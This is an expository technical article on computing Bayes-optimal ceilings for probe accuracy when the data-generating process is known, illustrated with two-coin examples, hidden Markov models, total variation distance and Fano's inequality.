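# Bayes-optimal classifiers as ceilings for probe accuracy when the generating process is known

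## What a probe measures and why its accuracy needs a known maximum

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the network's input. They take its accuracy as evidence of how much information about that property the network carries. In most applications, nobody knows how accurate the probe could have been, because nobody can write down the probabilities of the inputs when these are, for example, English sentences. But when the inputs come from a random process whose probabilities the experimenter has chosen, the experimenter can calculate the best accuracy that any classifier could reach on them. That maximum is the ceiling for the probe, and the rule that attains it is called the Bayes-optimal classifier.

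### Activations, probes and labels

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers into a new list and passes it on. These intermediate lists, or vectors, are the network's activations. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes one vector per token, often with thousands of entries. The entries are unlabeled, so looking at them is rarely enough to tell what they represent.

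To build a probe, a researcher runs many inputs through a trained network and records the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher labels each recording with the property being studied, such as a word's part of speech or whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. The researcher then fits a classifier to predict the label from the activations alone, and measures how often it is right on inputs not used in the fitting. The network itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many points at once without affecting the model. Their probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and rescales the result into probabilities for the possible labels. Linear probes remain common, although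 some researchers prefer a small neural network.

Probes have since found practical uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect cyber-offensive prompts to Google's language model, and its findings informed a deployment in products that the public uses. These probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. A monitor like this only has to catch attacks without flagging harmless prompts, but a researcher studying the network wants to know whether its activations contain the information being probed for. Even a perfect score can't show that the network uses that information, because probing measures only whether it is available in the representation, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out.

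### The two-coin example

Suppose coin A lands heads with probability 0.7 and coin B with probability 0.3. An experimenter picks one at random with equal probability, tosses it a fixed number of times, and feeds the resulting string of heads and tails to a network. The probe uses the network's activations after the last toss to predict the label, which is the coin that was tossed.

The chance level is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the input. Here it is 50%, because the two coins are equally frequent. If the probe scores 80%, that looks like a decent result with plenty of room for improvement, compared with 50% for chance and 100% for a perfect score.

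The best possible accuracy at telling coin A from coin B depends on the number of tosses. With one toss it is 70%, because the best guess is A after heads and B after tails, and each coin lands on its less likely side 30% of the time. The maximum rises to 78.4% with three tosses and 83.7% with five, so a probe that scores 80% on five-toss strings can improve by less than four percentage points. With 25 tosses the maximum is about 98%, and a score of 80% would mean that the network or the probe is losing much of the available evidence. No classifier can sustain 80% on three-toss strings, so a researcher who sees that score should suspect a small, lucky test sample or that the label reached the network by some route other than the tosses.

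Feder and Urbanke (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on tosses from a coin whose heads probability was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chance. They trained a second transformer on coins whose bias could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then ran both on the same strings from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, where loss is lower when a forecast gives more probability to what happened. The difference was 2.290 bits for two ideal predictors with the same background knowledge as the two networks. Feder and Urbanke scored forecasts of the next toss and trained no probe, but their benchmark, like the ceiling on probe accuracy, is calculated from the probabilities of the coins themselves.

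*Monotone Learning with Rectified Wire Networks* (2018) trains networks to identify which of two Markov chains generated a string in a four-letter alphabet. In a Markov chain, the probability of each letter depends only on the letter before it. Either chain can produce any 12-letter string, so even a classifier that used the exact probabilities of both chains would make mistakes. The optimal classifier picks the chain under which the string is more probable. On 25-letter strings it is right 99.1% of the time, and the best trained network fell 3% short of it. On 12-letter strings the shortfall was 6%. Without the optimal figures, a reader could not tell how much of each network's error was avoidable.

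### Likelihood, prior and posterior

All these maxima follow from the generating process, the explicit probability model that produces the input data. For the two coins, this process consists of picking a coin and then tossing it independently a fixed number of times. Three more terms describe how an observer who knows this process infers the coin from the tosses.

The prior is the probability of each label before any toss. Here it is uniform, meaning equal for all labels, so each coin has a prior of 0.5. The likelihood is the probability of the observed string if a given label is true. The posterior is the probability of each label once the string is known. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying the label's prior by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of these products over all labels.

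Suppose that the tosses come out heads, heads, tails. The likelihood under coin A is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. Under coin B it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The posterior probability of coin A is then

(0.5 × 0.147) / (0.5 × 0.147 + 0.5 × 0.063) = 0.0735 / 0.105 = 0.70.

The posterior for coin B is the remaining 0.30. The prior is uniform, so its factors of one half cancel, and the coin with the higher likelihood also has the higher posterior. These posteriors are the same as after a single head, because one head and one tail offset each other. After three heads in a row, the likelihoods are 0.343 for coin A and 0.027 for coin B, and the posterior for coin A rises to about 0.93.

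A posterior of 0.70 for coin A means that, in the long run, 30% of heads-heads-tails strings come from coin B. These strings are identical to the ones from coin A, so a probe that answers "A" gets them wrong, however well the network has processed the tosses.

There is also reason to expect a network to compute something like the posterior even if it is trained only to predict the next toss, not to name the coin. After heads, heads, tails, the correct probability of another head is 0.70 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is the average of the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by their posteriors. The earlier tosses affect this prediction only through those posteriors. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, make this argument for any finite set of hypotheses about where a sequence comes from. They argue that the activations of an ideal predictor need only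 represent the posterior over the hypotheses, and they trained linear probes on small transformers to check that a probe can recover it. Because the argument applies to an ideal predictor, a probe is needed to test how closely a real network approaches one.

### When the generating process is known

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, observe that natural language provides no true posterior to check a model against, so they train small networks on artificial tasks where the posterior is known exactly. In one of these tasks, each sequence reveals a hidden one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time. Every output that has not yet appeared is equally likely to be the next answer, so the best possible accuracy is 5% on the first pair and 50% on the nineteenth.

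Synthetic training sequences of this sort are the most common case. Many experimenters use hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and each state emits visible symbols with its own probabilities. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses a three-state model called Mess3 and a transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on it in 2024. Mess3 is small enough to enumerate every sequence of up to eight symbols and compute each one's probability and the exact posterior over the hidden states.

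A simulator can also supply the generating process if its rules are explicit enough to calculate the ceiling. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) studies transformers trained on stochastic games, where a player must form beliefs about a state it can only partly see. The calculation is trivial in a game without hidden information. The moves in Othello determine the position of every disc, so the ceiling for a probe that reads the board from a network's activations is exactly 100%, as Garg notes in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026).

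A researcher can sample test inputs from a known process and give them to a network that was never trained on that process, because the ceiling depends on the test inputs and their labels. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this with off-the-shelf language models, which read long sequences from a hidden Markov model. Probes fitted on 1,000 positions and tested on 4,000 others predict the exact posterior from activations at least 15,000 tokens into the sequence.

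*ProbabilityBench* (2026) applies the same idea to evaluation in general, with test cases on subjects such as peer review and credit risk that come with exact probabilities for each class. It also warns that accuracy measured on one sampled outcome per input can exceed the ceiling by luck, while expected accuracy calculated from those probabilities cannot.

### Lower comparisons and the missing upper one

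Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon did the same with translation systems and sentence embeddings, and Alain and Bengio independently proposed the idea for image recognition. Probe scores are hard to interpret, however, and Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low.

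For a long time, researchers mostly judged a probe's accuracy against baselines it should beat. The simplest is the majority-class baseline, the score from always predicting the most frequent label. Another is the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) made this comparison and found no reliable advantage for the trained network. A more elaborate baseline comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that a probe can learn only by memorising it word by word. On real parts of speech, a linear probe reached 97.2% and a small neural network 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. Because the neural network can memorise so much more, its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about the activations than the linear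 probe's 97.2%.

Researchers still regularly use random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents Hewitt and Liang's difference between the two scores as the way to put probe accuracy in context. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shuffles the posteriors of a hidden Markov model across its training examples and refits the probe, to rule out that the probe could fit any target.

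None of this establishes how much better the probe could have done. For an upper comparison, Belinkov lists human performance, the best published result, or a separate model trained to predict the label directly from the input. Each of these is only an estimate of the maximum, and a better model would change it. If the estimate is too low, the probe will seem to have recovered nearly everything there was to recover. When the generating process is known, one can calculate the maximum instead of estimating it.

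Comparing a probe's score with its ceiling can reverse a conclusion. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies whose true effects varied by a hidden amount, and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. The score was R², the share of the variation in a numerical label that the probe accounts for. When the test data shifted so that measurement noise dominated, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which could suggest that the network's internal representation had degraded. But the exact ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47. Before the shift, the probe recovered 78% of the range between the R² achievable from the noise levels alone and the ceiling for the full input, and after the shift it recovered 82%. The probe's score fell because the shifted data contained less information about the precision, although the network's own predictions did get worse,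 with errors 12 to 15 times larger.

Accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. In *THEIA*, Li (2026) built a network that handles arithmetic, comparison, set membership and logic in separate modules, and probed each module for whether any input to the whole problem was marked "unknown". After the arithmetic module, the probe scored 80.0%, against about 52% for always guessing the majority class. Li calculated the highest accuracy possible from the inputs that module receives, and 80.0% essentially reaches it. The remaining inputs enter later, so no probe at that point could detect an "unknown" among them. The 20% error rate is therefore not evidence that the module lost much information.

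## Why no probe can beat the maximum-likelihood rule

The posterior sets all of these ceilings. On heads-heads-tails, for example, no classifier can be right more than 70% of the time. Averaging the limits for all strings gives the best accuracy of any classifier that reads the tosses. A probe reads activations, which the network computes from the tosses, so the same limit applies to the probe.

### The best guess for each input

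Let x be the input, k a label and P(k|x) the posterior probability of k given x. A classifier that guesses k is right with probability P(k|x), so the best guess is the label with the largest posterior. Its chance of being right is max_k P(k|x), the largest posterior among all the labels. The ceiling is the average of this quantity over all inputs, with each input weighted by its probability p(x):

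ceiling = E[max_k P(k|x)] = Σ_x p(x) max_k P(k|x).

To see that no other rule does better, take any classifier g and write g(x) for the label it assigns to x. Its shortfall is

ceiling − accuracy of g = Σ_x p(x) [max_k P(k|x) − P(g(x)|x)].

None of the brackets can be negative, because the largest posterior is at least as large as the posterior of the label g outputs. Each bracket is the resulting drop in the probability of a correct answer on that input. Answering "B" to heads-heads-tails lowers this probability by 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and answering "B" to three heads lowers it by 0.85. If two labels tie for the largest posterior, the bracket is zero for both, so the classifier can output either.

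Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, derived the same rule for any number of classes while working on software that reads handwritten and printed symbols on maps. He assumed that the priors and class distributions were known, and called the resulting rules "Platonian ideals" because one has to estimate the distributions for real map symbols. He also noted that the rule stays optimal when classifiers may randomise. If a classifier answers "A" with some probability and "B" otherwise, its probability of being right is a weighted average of the two posteriors, which cannot exceed the larger one.

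For continuous measurements, an integral replaces the sum. *BOLT* (2025), a paper on estimating the Bayes error from data, notes that this integral is hard to compute in high dimensions even when all the distributions are known. This is one reason to calculate the ceiling from the inputs rather than the activations. A string of five tosses has only 32 possible values, while an activation vector may have thousands of entries and a distribution with no known formula.

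### Equally frequent labels

Write π_k for the prior of label k and p(x|k) for the likelihood. Bayes' rule gives P(k|x) = π_k p(x|k) / p(x), and substituting this into the formula for the ceiling cancels p(x):

ceiling = Σ_x max_k π_k p(x|k).

If all K labels are equally frequent, every π_k equals 1/K and moves outside the sum:

ceiling = (1/K) Σ_x max_k p(x|k).

When all labels have the same prior, the best rule is to pick the label under which the input is most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood classifier. *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (2022) describes a classifier that assigns stretches of 101 DNA letters to an adenovirus, COVID or SARS. Each genome has a prior of one third, so the genome with the largest posterior also has the largest likelihood. The classifier computes these likelihoods from the frequencies of letter triplets, so it is optimal only to the extent that those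 frequencies describe real genomes.

Communications engineers use the same rule to decide which of several equally probable codewords a sender transmitted over a noisy channel. *On the Optimality of Single-label and Multi-label Neural Network Decoders* (2025) shows that if the noise affects each symbol independently, the likelihood of a codeword is a product over symbols, so the receiver can add logarithms instead of multiplying. The likelihood of a sequence of coin flips is also a product. Each head multiplies the ratio of coin A's likelihood to coin B's by 7/3, and each tail multiplies it by 3/7. The ratio is above one whenever heads outnumber tails, so the maximum-likelihood classifier for the two coins is a majority vote.

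With five tosses, strings with the same number of heads have the same likelihood, so the 32 strings fall into six groups. For example, ten strings have exactly three heads, and each has probability 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.03087 under coin A, for a total of 0.30870.

| Heads | Strings | Probability under A | Probability under B | Best guess | Posterior of best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.16807 | 0.00243 | A | 0.986 |
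| 4 | 5 | 0.36015 | 0.02835 | A | 0.927 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.30870 | 0.13230 | A | 0.700 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.13230 | 0.30870 | B | 0.700 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.02835 | 0.36015 | B | 0.927 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00243 | 0.16807 | B | 0.986 |

The larger probabilities in the six rows add up to 1.67384. Half of that, 0.83692, is the 83.7% ceiling for five tosses. Most of the unavoidable errors come from strings that split three to two. These make up 44% of all strings, and even the best classifier gets 30% of them wrong.

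### Two labels and total variation distance

When there are two equally frequent labels, the ceiling depends only on how far apart the two distributions of inputs are. The relevant measure is the total variation distance, or TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each input:

TV = ½ Σ_x |p(x|A) − p(x|B)|.

It is 0 if the two labels produce exactly the same distribution and 1 if no input can come from both. The larger of any two numbers a and b equals (a + b + |a − b|)/2. Apply this to the two likelihoods of each input and sum over all inputs. The likelihoods under A add up to 1, those under B add up to 1, and the absolute differences add up to 2 × TV, so the sum of the larger likelihoods is 1 + TV. Dividing by the number of labels gives

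ceiling = (1 + TV) / 2.

For one toss, TV is ½ (|0.7 − 0.3| + |0.3 − 0.7|) = 0.4, and the ceiling is 70%. For five tosses, TV is 0.67384, which again gives a ceiling of 83.7%. With three or more labels, no single distance gives the ceiling, and one has to go back to the sum of the largest likelihoods.

*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula for medical prediction in a different way. A classifier that answers "A" or "B" is defined by the set S of inputs for which it answers "A". When the two labels are equally frequent, its accuracy is ½ + ½ [P(S|A) − P(S|B)], so the best classifier is the one whose S maximizes the difference in brackets. That maximum is the total variation distance between the input distributions for A and B.

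The formula also shows why a second toss does not help. Two heads have probability 0.49 under coin A and 0.09 under coin B, and these probabilities are reversed for two tails. The two mixed strings have probability 0.21 under both coins. TV is therefore ½ (0.40 + 0 + 0 + 0.40) = 0.4, the same as for one toss, and the ceiling stays at 70%. Suppose the first toss lands heads, so the best guess is A with a posterior of 0.70. A second head raises the posterior to 0.84, so A is still the best guess. A tail lowers it to 0.50, where A is as good a guess as B. A classifier that ignores the second toss therefore does just as well.

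The second toss gives information about the coin, but it affects only how confident the guess should be. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, in general, an additional measurement raises the best accuracy only if it sometimes changes which label is more probable. A third toss can do this, because two tails after an initial head make B the better guess, and the ceiling rises to 78.4%. A fourth toss doesn't raise it further, because it can produce a tie but can't make the other coin more probable.

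### From the input to the activations

Let f(x) be the activations that a network computes at some layer for input x, and let g be a probe that maps activations to a label. The probe's answer, g(f(x)), is determined by the string of tosses x and names a coin, so the probe and the network together form a classifier of x. No classifier of x can be more accurate than the ceiling, so the probe can't be either.

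This proof holds for any f and g, so a neural network probe of any size has the same ceiling as a linear probe. The ceiling is also the same for every layer that the same input has reached, and for the concatenated activations of all layers, because all of these are functions of the input x. Anything the network learned in training about coins in general cannot raise the ceiling, because the ceiling is the accuracy of a rule that already uses the exact probabilities.

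Some networks add random noise to their activations, for example by switching off randomly chosen units. The same string can then lead to different answers from the probe. Let q(k|x) be the probability that it answers k when the input is x. If the noise is independent of the label once x is fixed, the probe is right on x with probability

Σ_k q(k|x) P(k|x) ≤ max_k P(k|x),

because the left-hand side is a weighted average of the posteriors. Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, state this bound for software that diagnoses why a pupil made a mistake. A pupil who answers −4 to (−2)² may have read the problem as −(2²) or may have multiplied −2 by 2. Xu and Yu point out that a language model gains no evidence about which of these happened by writing out a long chain of reasoning first, because it generates the reasoning from the same answer plus independent randomness. By the same argument,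 a probe on activations from text that the model has generated itself has the same ceiling as a probe on the original input.

The probe's fitted weights are also random, since they depend on which examples were in the training set. The proof still holds for fresh test inputs because their labels are independent of this randomness, but it does not cover the training examples, whose labels were used to fit the weights. The ceiling therefore applies to expected accuracy on held-out data.

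Information theory has a related result called the data processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, written I, which is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof. With k for the label, x for the input and h for the activations, one can split the information that x and h together carry about k in two ways:

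I(k; x, h) = I(k; x) + I(k; h | x) = I(k; h) + I(k; x | h).

Once x is fixed, the activations add no information about the label, so I(k; h | x) is zero. The last term, I(k; x | h), cannot be negative, so I(k; h) is at most I(k; x). The two are equal only if the activations determine the same posterior as the input. They are equal whenever different inputs produce different activations, because the input can then be recovered from the activations, as *Conditional probing* (2021) notes for sentences and their representations.

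*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that a representation can be optimal for a task even if it preserves only the information needed for the best decision. Suppose that a network's activations after five tosses record only whether heads or tails came up more often. They contain 0.36 bits of information about the coin, compared with 0.45 bits in the full string, because they don't distinguish a five-to-zero string from a three-to-two string. A probe on these activations can still reach the 83.7% ceiling.

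### Why a later layer can give a better probe score

By the data processing inequality, each layer of a network can contain at most as much information as the one before it. Yet probes often improve from one layer to the next. Alain and Bengio discussed this in their original paper on linear probes, where linear classifiers predicted the label better from deeper layers. Their explanation was that networks distil the information into a form that a simple classifier can use.

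Suppose two sources each produce a pair of coin tosses. The first toss is fair for both. The second toss matches the first 90% of the time in source A and 10% in source B. The best rule is to answer A if the tosses match and B otherwise, which gives a ceiling of 90%. But a linear probe on the two raw tosses can be right at most 70% of the time, because no straight line separates heads-heads and tails-tails from the two mixed pairs. If a layer of the network computes whether the tosses match, a linear probe on that layer can reach 90%. The ceiling is still 90%, because the layer adds no information about the source.

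For this reason, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information relative to an agent that must learn from limited data, and proves that processing the input can increase information in this sense. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that a probe restricted to a certain class of functions can score better when it combines a classifier's outputs with signals from inside the classifier, even when those signals add nothing to what the outputs already reveal about the label. Neither result raises the ceiling on accuracy, because the ceiling is a maximum over all functions of the input, including those a linear probe cannot compute.

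### Conditions for the comparison

The ceiling must be calculated with the same label frequencies as the probe's test set. Suppose that 80% of the test strings come from coin A and each string has one toss. The probability of getting a head from A is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and from B it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. For a tail, the probabilities are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for A and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for B. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore answers "A" after either result, and the ceiling is 0.56 + 0.24 = 80%. The maximum-likelihood classifier ignores the label frequencies and answers "B" after a tail, so it is right only 0.56 + 0.14 = 70% of the time.

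With five tosses and the same 80% prior, two heads are enough to make A the better guess, because the prior odds of four to one outweigh the likelihood ratio of 3/7. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore outputs B only if there are fewer than two heads. It is right on 96.9% of the strings from A and 52.8% of those from B, or 88.1% overall. The maximum-likelihood classifier is right on 83.7% of the strings from each coin, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the prior. If a researcher calculated the ceiling for balanced data, a probe that scored 86% on these strings would appear to beat it, but the correct ceiling is 88.1%.

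For two labels with any priors, the formula from Chowdhury and colleagues becomes

ceiling = ½ + ½ Σ_x |π_A p(x|A) − π_B p(x|B)|.

In the one-toss example, the two differences are 0.50 and 0.10, which again gives 80%. Chowdhury and colleagues mostly use balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the accuracies on each label. Its ceiling is (1 + TV)/2 regardless of how frequent the labels are, and the maximum-likelihood classifier attains it. Balanced accuracy is therefore convenient for a test set with unequal label frequencies, as long as the researcher also reports it for the probe.

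The 83.7% ceiling also assumes that the probe is tested on the same distribution of inputs and answers every string. If a researcher tests the probe only on five-toss strings in which at least four tosses agree, the best accuracy is 94.5%, because this removes all the three-to-two splits. Letting the probe decline to answer can have the same effect. Hjort's classifiers have a "doubt" option with a loss of c, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and the best policy is to answer only when the largest posterior exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the classifier would decline on every three-to-two split and score 94.5% on the 56% of strings it answers.

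Finally, the label may influence the activations only through the visible inputs. If the experimenter begins the strings from coin A with a different symbol, the activations depend on that symbol as well as the tosses, and a probe could reach 100% accuracy from the symbol alone. Noise can have the same effect if its size depends on the label. Chowdhury and colleagues make this point about medical records, where a measurement process that differs between patients with and without a disease can create an apparent difference as well as hide a real one. In such cases the proof still holds for the complete input, including the symbol or the noise, but the ceiling for the tosses alone no longer applies.

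### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality bounds the accuracy of a classifier when one knows how much uncertainty about the label remains, but not the full set of posteriors. The remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(k|x), the average number of bits needed to identify the label after seeing the input. If a classifier has error rate e on K possible labels, then

H(k|x) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(K − 1),

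where H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The right-hand side splits the uncertainty into two questions. Finding out whether the classifier's guess is wrong takes at most H₂(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, identifying the true label among the other K − 1 takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Xu and Yu tighten the second part for a single observed input by counting only the labels that are still possible. With two labels it vanishes, because a wrong guess leaves only one alternative.

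For five tosses, the conditional entropy is 0.553 bits, so Fano's inequality caps accuracy at 87.1%. The exact ceiling is 83.7%. If a probe scored 85% on a very large test set, a researcher who relied on Fano's inequality would miss the sign that something had gone wrong. For a single toss, Fano's inequality gives the exact ceiling of 70%, because every input leaves the same posteriors of 0.70 and 0.30. The bound becomes loose when some inputs are much easier to classify than others.

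Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, review many bounds of this kind, including one in the other direction, which states that the lowest achievable error rate is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. For five tosses, the best achievable accuracy is therefore at least 72.3%, and the two bounds together leave a range of almost 15 percentage points. Sason and Verdú write that such bounds are of interest because the exact minimum error can rarely be computed directly. For the two coins, it is easy to compute. Using the conditional entropy also saves no work when the generating process is known, because calculating it takes the same posteriors and the same average over inputs as calculating the ceiling itself.

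Fano's inequality is more useful for converting a probe's accuracy into a lower bound on information. If two labels are equally frequent and a probe has error rate e, the activations contain at least 1 − H₂(e) bits about the label. If a probe is right on 80% of five-toss strings, the activations therefore contain at least 0.28 of the 0.45 bits available in the tosses. The true amount may be larger, since the probe may not have extracted all of it.

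## Fixing the label, the prior and the visible inputs

Before computing a ceiling, a researcher must decide which quantity the probe should predict, how often each of its values occurs, and which part of the input could have influenced the activations. Each decision can move the ceiling by several percentage points, which is often more than the gap between the ceiling and the probe. Garg recommends fixing the target and the available information before looking at probe scores. Otherwise, researchers are tempted to choose the comparison that makes the probe look best.

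### The drawn label and the optimal guess

In the two-coin example, the label for a "coin" probe could be either the coin the experimenter tossed or the optimal guess, which is A if most tosses landed heads and B otherwise. On five-toss strings, these labels differ 16.3% of the time, because coin A sometimes produces mostly tails and coin B sometimes produces mostly heads.

The ceiling is 83.7% if the label is the drawn coin, but 100% if the label is the optimal guess, because a classifier can always compute that guess by counting the heads in the string.

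The ceiling for a probe that predicts the drawn coin is 83.7%, so a researcher who compares a score of 83.7% with 100% will report a gap of 16.3 percentage points that doesn't exist. The ceiling for a probe that predicts the optimal guess is 100%. If this probe is right on 90% of strings, it is ten percentage points below its ceiling, but it will appear to exceed the ceiling if it is compared with 83.7%.

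One can't convert between a probe's accuracy on the optimal guess and its accuracy on the drawn coin without knowing which strings it gets wrong. If all the probe's disagreements with the optimal guess are on three-to-two splits, its accuracy on the drawn coin is 79.7%, because each disagreement lowers the chance of being right from 0.70 to 0.30. If they are all on strings of five heads or five tails, its accuracy is only 74.0%. One can easily score the same predictions against both labels, but each score needs its own ceiling.

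The drawn label takes no extra work to record, and accuracy on it measures how much of the usable evidence the probe recovers. Using the optimal guess as the label removes the randomness that no probe could predict, but it requires the exact posterior for every input and a rule for ties. With four tosses, 26.5% of strings have two heads and two tails. A probe that breaks these ties differently from the researcher would disagree with the label on all of them, although it would be just as accurate on the drawn coin.

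Many studies of hidden Markov models use the posterior over hidden states as the probe's target, which *Pretty Linear Liars* and *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) call the belief state. Each sequence of tokens has exactly one belief state, so a probe could in principle predict it perfectly, even when the hidden state remains uncertain. A high R² for the belief state is therefore not comparable with the accuracy ceiling for the hidden state.

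Zhang and colleagues also probed for the output of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of hidden states given all the observed tokens. They found the posterior easier to decode than several related quantities. The Viterbi output is a function of the tokens, so its ceiling is 100% for activations that depend on the whole sequence. Activations at earlier positions may have a lower ceiling, because later tokens can change which sequence of states is most probable.

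Labels estimated from data need similar care. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in individual cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. The true variation is unknown, so Garg estimated it from half of the cells and gave the model only the other half. If the same cells had supplied both the label and the input, repeating the estimate on the input would have recovered the label exactly.

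### Choosing the label frequencies

An experimenter who draws the labels can make them equally frequent, so that a classifier can't score well by always giving the most common answer. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives this reason for testing on balanced classes when a few classes dominate the training data.

The frequencies that the process produces are better for measuring how well the network tracks that process in normal use. *Pretty Linear Liars* lists every short sequence once, but it keeps these frequencies by weighting each sequence by its probability under the hidden Markov model when fitting the probe.

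Weighting every string equally, instead of by how often the coins produce it, would give the wrong ceiling. Of the 32 possible five-toss strings, 20 are three-to-two splits. These splits are 62.5% of the possible strings, but the coins produce them only 44.1% of the time. An unweighted average of the largest posterior over the 32 strings is 78.9%, almost five points below the correct ceiling.

The ceiling calculation, the probe's training data and its test data should all use the same frequencies, whatever the researcher chooses. Suppose that 80% of the training strings come from coin A, but only half of the test strings do. The best rule for the training data is right on 96.9% of the strings from coin A but only 52.8% of those from coin B, so it scores 74.9% on the test strings. A probe that learned this rule perfectly would seem to fall nearly nine points short of the test ceiling of 83.7%.

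Logit adjustment can correct the probe after training. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes this method, which subtracts the logarithm of each label's training frequency from that label's score before converting scores into probabilities. For a string with two heads, the evidence favors B by ln(7/3) = 0.85, but the 80% training prior favors A by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the uncorrected probe predicts A. Subtracting the prior leaves 0.85 in favor of B, the correct guess for balanced data. To match another test distribution, one can then add the logarithms of its label frequencies.

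The correction works only if the probe's probabilities are accurate for its training data, which may not be true of a linear probe on a complicated representation. When the generating process is known, the researcher can avoid the problem by sampling new training data with the right frequencies.

Discarding surplus examples of a common label at random is also safe, because it changes the prior but not the likelihoods. If the choice of which examples to discard also depends on the input, the likelihoods change and the researcher has to recalculate them.

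### A separate ceiling at each position

A causal language model's activations at position t depend only on tokens 1 to t. For the two coins, the ceiling is therefore 70% at the first two positions, 78.4% at the next two and 83.7% at the fifth. If a probe's score pools equal numbers of activations from all five positions, its ceiling is the average over those positions, 76.1%. Comparing the pooled score with 83.7% would create a false gap of 7.6 points.

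The ceiling can also change between layers at the same position. A transformer's embedding layer represents each token separately, so its activations at the fifth position depend only on the fifth toss, and the ceiling there is 70%. In the later layers, after attention has combined information from different positions, the ceiling is 83.7%. If attention runs in both directions, the higher ceiling applies at every position in those layers, because the activations at each one can depend on all five tosses.

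The rise can be much steeper in a hidden Markov model. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* uses a process called Zero-One-Random, which repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Suppose a sequence is equally likely to begin at any of the three points in the cycle, and the label is the point it has reached. The ceiling is 33.3% before any digits, 66.7% after one and 83.3% after two. After two digits, only "10" is still ambiguous, because either digit could be the random one. The third digit resolves this, so the ceiling is 100% from then on.

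Miscounting positions can also produce false gaps. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, each sequence begins with an extra start token, and the model predicts each token from an activation that depends only on the tokens before it. With the two coins, the activation for predicting the third toss would therefore depend on two tosses, and the probe's ceiling would be 70%. A researcher who thought the activation depended on three tosses would compare the probe with 78.4%.

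If the hidden state changes over time, the label must also refer to the state at a specific time. Suppose the experimenter switches coins with probability 0.2 after every toss. After one toss, the ceiling is 70% for identifying the coin just tossed and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% for identifying the coin about to be tossed. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* likewise distinguishes the posterior for a state before the model receives the token that the state emits from the posterior afterwards.

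Visible inputs can include information about the process itself. In one task, Agarwal and colleagues generated each sequence from a new five-state hidden Markov model and placed ten tokens encoding its transition and emission probabilities before the observations. They calculated the exact posterior at every position using these probabilities, which is appropriate because the network receives them. Without the opening tokens, the correct posterior would average over all the models that could have produced the observations, and the ceiling would generally be lower.

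### Four flags in THEIA

Different parts of a network may also receive different inputs. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when comparing stages of the visual system. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* describes "sequential ideal observer analysis", which calculates the best possible performance from the signals available at a given stage. *Temporal information loss in the macaque early visual system* compares the signal-to-noise ratio in absorbed photons, electrical currents in the eye's cone cells, nerve impulses on the way to the cortex, and the animal's behavior. In that analysis the signal only deteriorates from stage to stage, but a network can also receive new inputs partway through.

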